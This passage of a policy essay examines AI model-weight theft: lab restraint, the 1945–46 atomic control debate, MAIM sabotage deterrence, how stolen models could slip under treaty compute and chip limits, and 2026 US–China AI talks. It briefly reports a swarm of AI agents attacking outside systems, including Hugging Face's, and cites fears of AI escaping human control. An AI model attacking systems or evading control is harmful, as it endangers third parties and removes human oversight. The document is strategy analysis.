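Theft makes that gap much smaller. If the careful company builds the model and a state steals it, a less careful developer has it too. Suppose theft has a 70% chance of happening and brings the odds of a good outcome back down to 60%. Building then gives a 66% chance overall, only six points better than stopping. If theft brings the odds down to 50%, because the less careful developer gets the model sooner, building gives 59% and stopping becomes slightly better. So the objection depends on the careful developer being able to keep what it builds, and these strategies assume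 that it can't.

Amodei's warning about authoritarian powers has the same weakness. If one of those powers steals the weights, building the model also gives that power AI, and sooner than it would otherwise have it. Democracies would still have the model as well and could use it to defend themselves. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the danger a defender with the same model can prevent, which is much more for software flaws than for pathogens.

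The objection does have considerable force for a single company, though, because a thief can steal from its competitors instead. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them. If one company doesn't train a model, a Chinese spy can probably steal a similar one from another American company a few months later. So *g* is about three months for that company, even if China would need a year to build the model itself. In the earlier example, one company's restraint would avert $4.2 billion of expected harm but give up $20 billion of benefit.

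If all the companies in a country hold back together, the thief has no similar model to steal. In the example, this raises the expected harm averted to $16.8 billion if China is a year behind. Most of the benefit may also be delayed rather than lost, since the companies can train the model once they can protect it. This is a stronger argument for government rules, which Amodei also wants, than for a promise by one company.

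Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that American restraint would slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse algorithms and weights to steal. A pause therefore shrinks the American lead less when a rival depends more on theft. Suppose American companies stopped advancing for six months, and a third of Chinese progress came from copying them. China would make about four months' progress in that time, so the American lead would shrink by about four months instead of six.

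Such pauses can still use up a country's lead. With China nine months behind, two of them would leave a lead of one month, and a third would put China ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the industry should slow down but rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei believes that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

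A single company has the best case for restraint when it is far ahead of everyone, including its domestic competitors. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is alone in the lead fits that situation well, because no less careful company is about to overtake it. But Anthropic can't be sure it is alone, because a state may have secretly copied its weights.

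## The atomic scientists' argument that there was no secret to keep

Holding back is easier to justify if rivals hold back too, so some people who expect to lose a lead would rather negotiate than guard it. The best-known precedent dates from 1945 and 1946, when physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb argued that the United States had no lasting secret to protect and that governments should instead put atomic energy under international control. The physicists were roughly right about how soon the American monopoly would end, but governments never agreed on such control.

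### The case for international control

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, set out the argument on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the Secretary of War that, without an international agreement, the United States might try to protect itself by keeping the bomb secret or by building so many bombs that nobody would dare attack.

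The atomic scientists rejected secrecy because physicists abroad already knew the basic facts. The Franck Report predicted that Soviet scientists would retrace the American work within a few years, however carefully the United States hid it. Cornering the world's uranium would not help for long either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had uranium of its own.

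The atomic scientists rejected building more bombs than everyone else because a larger arsenal cannot stop a surprise attack. An enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs already hidden in American cities. Without an agreement, they could suggest only scattering industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth destroying. They thought other nations might overcome the American head start three or four years after the first demonstration of the bomb, and draw level in eight or ten. That might be all the time the country had to move its cities, so it served as an adaptation buffer, though moving cities would cost far more than patching software.

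After Hiroshima, scientists argued publicly that there was no secret to keep. Time's *Heads Up* quoted the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, who said the greatest secret had been that building a bomb was possible. They expected other countries to build one in two to five years. President Truman accepted part of the argument and told Congress that foreign researchers could in time match American theoretical knowledge. In November, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT called for "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind". The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that one of their supporters, the physicist Louis Ridenour, had warned that a bomb could fit inside a grand piano.

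Manhattan Project scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its first book, *One World or None*, came out in 1946 and sold 100,000 copies, according to the federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). Two contributors, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, thought almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years without stealing anything. Another, Edward Condon, wrote that guarding against smuggled bombs would take a tighter police state than any in history, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

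The atomic scientists argued that competent physicists anywhere could discover what a bomb required, so other countries would soon have bombs, and nobody could defend against them. They concluded that only international control could keep any country safe.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Most forecasters had expected it to take longer.

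| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago | Autumn 1945 | Two to five years | 1947–50 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Six years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
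| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Groves ran the Manhattan Project and knew more about it than anyone, yet he predicted the longest wait for a Soviet bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how his estimate rose from about ten years in September 1945 to as many as twenty in November. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and industry. He also knew, as most other forecasters did not, that a trust under his control had secured 97% of the world's known uranium.

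Gordin, a historian, finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet bomb to take longer, and their forecasts were less accurate. But the physicists were partly lucky. A uranium shortage and a ruined economy did slow the Soviet programme, as Groves had expected, but he did not foresee that Stalin would force an impoverished country to build a nuclear industry regardless. Not all the physicists expected a Soviet bomb soon. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb's design at Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come".

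According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union an estimated one to two years. Without them, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, very close to what Szilard, Seitz and Bethe predicted.

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb grew more precise but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the agency learned early in 1947 that a chemical plant in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The shipments could have helped produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted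 prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore.

These errors affected policy, because officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to give it up in negotiations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces Truman's confidence in early 1946 directly to Groves. Groves's secrecy rules also silenced people who could have corrected him, including Szilard and two of the government's senior science advisers.

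### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to plan international control. A group of consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman and Oppenheimer as the leading scientist, wrote most of the plan. They finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March.

The consultants did not think inspectors could reliably police bomb-making materials in plants that governments owned, so they proposed that governments own no such plants. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium, run the mines, refineries and dangerous reactors, and do any research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat so that nobody could make bombs from it. In its letter introducing the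 plan, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee saw little hope in merely promising to outlaw atomic weapons.

The plan also prepared for a government that violated the agreement. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries so that none had a decisive share. A government that wanted bombs would have to seize the plants on its territory, which would reveal its intentions to everyone, and would then need time to turn the material into weapons. Other countries could use that time to take over the plants on their own soil and arm themselves. The consultants hoped this would remove most of the advantage of cheating.

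The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. It would share some theory during the negotiations and more once the Authority existed, starting with whatever the Authority needed to take control of raw materials. American plants and bombs would stay where they were in the early years, which would leave the country well placed if the plan collapsed. The consultants thought that learning the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. Even with the theory, a rival would need a major programme lasting many years.

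### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch altered it considerably before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | UN Authority owns uranium and all dangerous activities | Authority runs dangerous activities; private companies mine and refine | Ban on making or using atomic weapons |
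| Early steps | Authority takes control of raw materials | Survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic weapons within three months |
| Response to violations | Seized plants give warning, and other countries arm | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own laws set the penalty |
| Security Council veto | No change proposed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

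Baruch made abolishing the veto his main demand, though Acheson and others thought it pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war whether or not it had a veto.

The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had any good way to check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

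### Why the talks failed

Historians disagree about how much to blame the negotiators. Many think Baruch was only weakly committed to an agreement and preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. The Soviets were no keener on an agreement. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's plan, and may partly have wanted to learn about the American programme.

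A different president might have helped, but it is hard to be confident. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently had he lived. Craig and Radchenko, however, judge that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had several problems, any of which might have been enough to make them fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners, which its leaders saw as a grave danger. Any staged plan also required one side to take a risk first, and the two governments disagreed about how large each risk was. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, puts more weight on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit everyone.

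Problems with inspections and timing are the most convincing explanation for why no deal was reached, because they did not depend on who was negotiating. Baruch's vanity made a deal less likely, but Stalin is unlikely to have accepted even the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which would also have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines and reactors.

### From a short-lived secret to an agreement

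The scientists had good evidence that the American lead would end, which gave the United States a reason to want an agreement but gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait. Stalin could expect to have a bomb within a few years without admitting any inspectors. In exchange for access to his country, the Americans were offering to give up a monopoly they were going to lose anyway. Time magazine wrote in 1945 that American bargaining power was shrinking every month. American disarmament would still have been worth something to Stalin, but Baruch's plan left it until late in the process.

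The American public also accepted the scientists' premise but not their conclusion. In surveys from September 1945, about 90% of respondents expected other countries to have the bomb before long, but about 70% opposed sharing the secret. If both figures describe the same population, at least 60% held both views. The two views are consistent, since a temporary lead can be worth keeping.

Franck and his colleagues wrote that if an agreement looked unlikely, the United States might do better to delay showing the world that the bomb worked, so that the race would begin later and with a larger American head start. But they cautioned that other nations might already know about the bomb, and that hiding it could make them more suspicious. Still, Franck and his colleagues accepted that a secret could be worth keeping even if it would last only a few years.

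The atomic scientists also knew that a signed agreement would not be enough, because no nation could stake its existence on another's promise. *Atomic Power and World Order*, a Yale study by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), described the same difficulty. Control needed voluntary agreement, but states were unlikely to disarm on promises. By November 1949, after the Soviet test, the Federation of American Scientists was rethinking its policy. The federation warned in its newsletter that if a control system disarmed the United States but left another country a loophole, the false sense of security could be worse than an arms race. Its members doubted that any plan would soon win unanimous support.

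The claim that nobody could defend against the bomb was a better reason to expect agreement, because it applied to both sides. But the lack of a defense also made deterrence possible, since a government that cannot stop a retaliatory attack has good reason not to provoke one. In its 2007 introduction to *One World or None*, the Federation of American Scientists noted that its contributors had not foreseen the Cold War and had expected deterrence to be much less reliable than it seems to have been. The book's title presented world government and destruction as the only alternatives. Neither has happened so far, though the risk has been considerable.

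### The opposite lesson

American officials responded to the failure of the talks by trying to stay ahead. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1953, Oppenheimer recalled the rule as "Let us keep ahead" and thought this was no longer nearly sufficient. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. After the Soviet atomic test, the United States developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1952. This new lead lasted three years, until the Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

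Truman kept tighter secrecy than he might otherwise have chosen, partly because newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in February 1946. Some of that secrecy did more to confuse Americans than to hinder the Soviet Union. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven, a number so secret that the planners did not know it.

Even careful secrecy could backfire. In August 1945 Groves released an official history of the project, partly to establish what its scientists could discuss openly. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction can shut a reactor down. Groves had the sentence removed from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

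But protecting what the United States had did some good. Gordin judges that the American hold on uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project. The scientists were right that such a monopoly could not last, but it delayed the Soviets even though they were trying as hard as they could.

### Algorithmic insights and model weights

The atomic secret was more like an AI developer's algorithmic insights (its methods and know-how for training models) than its weights. Other researchers can rediscover a training method, much as Soviet physicists could work out how a chain reaction behaves. A rival that learns a method works also knows it is worth pursuing. Ord guesses that even an AI group with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Developers would then have almost no lead in which to make a powerful system safe, so Ord wants them to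 do that work alongside the research that makes AI more capable. He acknowledges that Soviet spying may have succeeded because of unusual circumstances, such as the number of communist sympathisers in Britain and America.

Nobody can rediscover a particular set of weights, because a competitor that trains an equally good model will end up with different numbers. The atomic scientists' main premise therefore suggests that rivals will eventually build similar models, but it does not show that guarding the weights is futile. The weights are a real secret, and the dispute is about whether anyone can protect them.

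A thief also gains much more from weights than the Soviet Union could from atomic theory. The consultants estimated that a country that learned the theory would still need years to build a bomb, but a state with suitable computers can run a stolen model almost at once. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a stolen bomb that the thief could copy for almost nothing. The American monopoly lasted long enough for a year of talks at the United Nations, whereas the theft of a new model could end a developer's lead within days.

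The warning system in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would not work for weights either, because seizing a uranium plant would alert everyone, whereas a spy can copy a file and leave the original in place. An international authority might be able to monitor chips and data centres, which are much harder to hide, and some current proposals for AI agreements rely on this. The plan's consultants also believed that denaturing would make nuclear fuel useless for weapons, but this turned out to be technically impossible. Their mistake is a warning against relying on untested safeguards, such as filtering a frontier model's training data.

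Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote about the Baruch Plan partly for its lessons about AI, point to other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, and AI already has large commercial uses, so restrictions would have a higher economic cost. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit. A government might therefore be more willing to limit its warheads than its AI capabilities.

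Gordin also thinks AI is harder to forecast than the Soviet bomb was. The Americans were watching one rival try to build something the Americans had already built, while people predicting human-level AI cannot be sure what they are predicting. Hidden theft would make it even harder to judge how much time is left to negotiate.

History gives little reason to think rivals would agree. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Oxford researchers, finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The American renunciation of biological weapons fits that pattern, since the United States kept its nuclear arsenal as a substitute.

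## International agreement and deterrence instead of a guarded lead

The atomic scientists wanted the United States to trade away its monopoly on the bomb before the monopoly expired. Some people similarly argue that if a rival can steal the American lead in AI, the United States can get the most for that lead by negotiating soon, while the rival is still behind. Others expect states to restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one state dominate the rest.

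### Trading a lead while it lasts

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closest to citing theft as a reason to seek international agreement instead of relying on a guarded lead. Its 2026 report on automated AI research puts the American lead over China at about eight months and calls it potentially fragile because China could steal model weights. Partly for that reason, IFP wants the US government to lay the groundwork now for cooperation with China. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread anyway, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year.

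IFP still wants the United States to keep its lead. It thinks tighter export controls and measures against distillation might extend the lead to more than two years, which would give American negotiators more leverage. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Both plans depend on security, because a longer lead gives China more reason to steal as well as to make concessions, and one theft could erase a two-year lead as easily as an eight-month one.

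Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls and very strong protection of weights preserved its lead, because it could then control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Anyone who assumes the weights will be stolen can't count on that protection, and so loses much of the hope that the United States could manage without an agreement.

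Most advocates of an agreement have reasons other than the theft of model weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt led by the United States and China because they fear that AI much smarter than humans would escape human control. They count the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. Amodei wants global coordination as the last of three steps towards slower AI development, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. An essay in Lawfare argues that racing would be a mistake even if the two countries were level. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends talks alongside competition because China will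 develop advanced AI whatever the United States does.

All these arguments would hold even if every developer had perfect security. An agreement meant to address the danger of ever more powerful AI mainly has to stop new training, while one meant to address theft also has to control copies of existing models.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known alternative to a treaty is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, so the rivals would sabotage its project before it got that far. If every government expects this, none should start such a project.

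A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, starting by spying on the rival project. It could then interfere covertly, for instance by stealing the weights or having an insider tamper with a training run. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply could follow, and physical attacks would come later.

MAIM needs espionage because a state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that any developer could keep out a superpower's spies, and MAIM makes use of this weakness. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most developers as remarkably lax and advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. On this view, a developer that reached SL5 could make the world more dangerous, because a rival that could no longer spy on it might assume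 the worst and attack.

Theft also makes MAIM less necessary. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate, partly because China could very likely steal a model and stay competitive. A commenter defending MAIM under the article replied that the danger lies in the gap between the two countries' abilities, and that a gap of a few weeks could become decisive if AI research accelerates sharply. The commenter also said that stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

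That suggests theft could replace a missile strike, which would be much better. But a state that expects to copy a rival's model has a reason to let the rival finish it, because wrecking the training run would destroy what the state hopes to steal. Its threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when it expects to be unable to steal the model.

### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence relies on an obvious trigger, the launch of a missile, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney ask when China would decide that the United States had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line, because it is the most plausible way for one country to leap ahead. They also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Nobody has specified how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke retaliation, yet no rival has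 taken the grid down.

David Abecassis objected that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even on that timeline, a government would have to notice when the research began. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that states could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. They have a point, but a policy of sabotage on suspicion makes a false alarm more dangerous.

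An attack might also fail, or only delay the project, since the company can rebuild a data centre or train somewhere else. The attacker would be taking a large risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer living with an American lead to attacking.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised the more basic problem that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose to successful sabotage. If an attack has an 80% chance of stopping the project, racing still leaves a 20% chance of success, while giving up leaves none. The threat therefore deters only if the attack or its consequences would do more harm than losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection,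 and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This strengthens the threat somewhat, but mostly through fear of a wider conflict, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme frames the strategic situation correctly but, as proposed, is unlikely to be effective or stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could still end up threatening each other with sabotage by default. Hendrycks and Khoja see these threats as a step toward verified agreements, since governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one.

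### What theft does to limits on training

Treaty proposals usually limit the computing power used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes disagreement over whether to count only the first stage of training or also later improvements and the computing power used to run the model. Theft makes this choice more important, because someone who steals a trained model needs computing power only to improve or run it.

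The draft agreement from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A state that steals a finished model performs none of the operations that went into training it, so these limits would not cover the theft.

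The thief could even retrain the model without reaching the lower limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a model with a trillion parameters on 300 million tokens, about as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fifth of the amount that would require approval. A rule could count the original training toward the total, but inspectors would then have to know which model the thief started from.

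Limits on chips do more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as processing speed. A cap on speed restricts anyone running many copies of a model, even if someone else trained it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also propose to ban clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a four-terabyte model would need about 50 of them just to hold its weights. If the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, which usually makes a model somewhat less capable, 13 chips would be enough, which is within the proposed limit.

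A state that kept to the limit could therefore run a stolen model in secret, but only on a small scale. It could not use the model to replace thousands of researchers or attack thousands of networks at once, but a few specialists could still ask it for help with a weapon.

| Treaty rule | Effect on a state that trains its own model | Effect on a state that steals one |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Limits how capable the model can be | Very little |
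| Chip registry and inspections | Limits training and use | Limits how many copies it can run |
| Approval of each model that large data centres run | Limits use | Limits use, if inspectors can recognise the model |
| Duty to guard weights | None | Makes theft harder |

Some of the most promising ways to check compliance were designed for the first row and would not stop a thief. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips couldn't join with other groups for a large training run, but they could still answer users' questions efficiently, so a thief could use them to run a stolen model.

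"Compute accounting" is better suited to dealing with theft. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done, inspectors repeat some of the work to check the record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a serious violation. To detect the use of stolen weights, inspectors would need to check which model did the work as well as how much work was done. A fingerprint in the weights might help if the victim was willing to tell inspectors what to look for.

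Inspectors also need to repeat the work in a place that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and no such place exists yet. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical inspections could often replace the missing technology. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a state could cheat with consumer graphics cards.

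### A treaty duty to guard weights

An agreement can control all use of a model only if it covers every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. So an agreement cannot fully replace security, because its limits on use depend on knowing where the copies are.

A treaty could require each side to protect its own weights. One precedent in nuclear law is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which since its 2005 amendment has covered material inside a member's own borders. The US and Chinese governments would both benefit from keeping frontier models away from terrorists and criminals. Each would also have some interest in the other's precautions, because a model stolen from a Chinese company could help someone attack the United States, and vice versa.

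Such a duty is awkward to verify, because a government that shows inspectors its defences also shows them how to get in. The two sides could agree on a common standard and have a body they both trust test compliance. Or they could begin with a standard aimed at criminals, roughly SL3, which reveals less about how each would stop the other's intelligence service, but they would then need another way to protect themselves from each other.

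Promises not to steal have a poor record, though they are the most obvious form of agreement. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A promise about model weights would be harder to keep, because governments also want the weights for military reasons.

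MAIM conflicts with a strict duty to guard weights if the same measures that prevent copying also prevent observation. Copying and observation can be partly separated, since a government could let inspectors count its chips and measure their power consumption while keeping them away from the weights. But a developer that wanted to preserve MAIM could not hide its project as fully as SL5 might otherwise allow.

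### Spies as inspectors

Governments have long used intelligence to verify treaties. American and Soviet satellites counted missiles during the Cold War, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues likewise propose that intelligence agencies help find hidden AI chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. IFP wants American agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power that work without China's cooperation.

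A spy inside an AI developer's network can steal the model weights as well as report on progress, whereas a satellite that counts missiles can't take them. Mutual spying therefore helps verification most when it stays outside the network and monitors chips, buildings and electricity use. This kind of monitoring can show how much computing a country does, but it gives little indication of whether the country is running its own model or someone else's. Evidence of that would probably have to come from an insider or a break-in, and a government that detected a break-in could not tell whether the intruder was checking compliance or stealing.

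Inspections create a similar risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Protected hardware might let two sides test a model without revealing its weights, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

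The United States and China began regular talks on AI risk in September 2026. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

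Both governments then confirmed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue was due to meet again in November, and press reports compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement kept "AI".

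President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

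The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of these announcements limits training, counts chips or requires anyone to protect model weights. The incident channel could still be useful if criminals stole a frontier model, because the developer's government could warn the other before the criminals used it. It would be much less useful if one of the two governments were the thief, because that government would deny the other's accusation. The talks might achieve the modest goals IFP recommends, which are to work out common guidelines for the riskiest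 AI research and to start discussing which verification technologies each side would accept.

### Why a state that can steal would bargain

China has less reason to accept limits if it can steal the technology it wants. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it hopes that smuggled chips and stolen technology will keep its models only one or two years behind American ones, rather than four or five.

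The temptation to steal frontier models is growing. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that the leading models had started to give an advantage in hacking. Because Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, China would also have to steal it to learn what it could do. China could learn what such a model can do from shared test results instead, but the model would be just as useful to Chinese hackers.

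How much theft weakens the case for a deal depends on what each side wants from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American lead is worth $100 billion to the United States and costs China $150 billion. Mutual limits would end the lead, but the lower risk of disaster would be worth $20 billion to each country. Without theft, the United States should accept the limits in return for other concessions worth at least $80 billion, and China should be willing to concede up to $170 billion. If theft would erase the lead anyway, both figures fall as theft becomes more likely.

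| Chance that theft erases the lead | Least the United States should accept | Most China should concede |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 billion | $170 billion |
| 70% | $10 billion | $65 billion |
| Certain | Nothing; it could itself concede $20 billion | $20 billion |

The table supports negotiating early, because the United States can ask for much more while China still doubts that it can steal the lead. The objection fails because both countries fear a disaster, so the table shows both gaining from the limits even if theft is certain. Without that shared benefit, certain theft would leave them with nothing to trade.

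Whether China sees such a benefit is therefore crucial. Theft does not protect it from an engineered pandemic, or from a model that escapes human control, since a stolen copy would have the same faults as the original. But if China's government thinks these dangers are remote, or that it can manage them better than the Americans can, it will see little reason to give up a programme of theft that works.

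The United States could also bargain with its computing power, which a spy cannot copy. IFP estimates that the country has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. Washington could trade access to chips for inspections or limits on their use, which would give China a reason to negotiate even after a theft. However, Washington tightened export limits before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that it would rather withhold the chips than trade them.

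Penalties might also change China's calculation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends committing in advance to responses such as sanctions if a state steals model weights. Such a threat deters theft only to the extent that the thief expects to be caught. If sanctions would cost China $50 billion but the United States had only a 20% chance of detecting the theft and proving who did it, the expected penalty would be $10 billion, far less than the value of a $150 billion lead.

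The United States would also be negotiating without knowing whether China had already stolen the weights. If it had, China could let the talks continue while it ran the stolen model.

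## Government-run development as the answer to theft

An AI company trying to keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service faces an organisation with far more spies and legal protection. Some people conclude that private developers will fail and that only another state could succeed. They want the government to take over part of the work of protecting frontier AI, or to run its development outright.

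### Why companies might need a state

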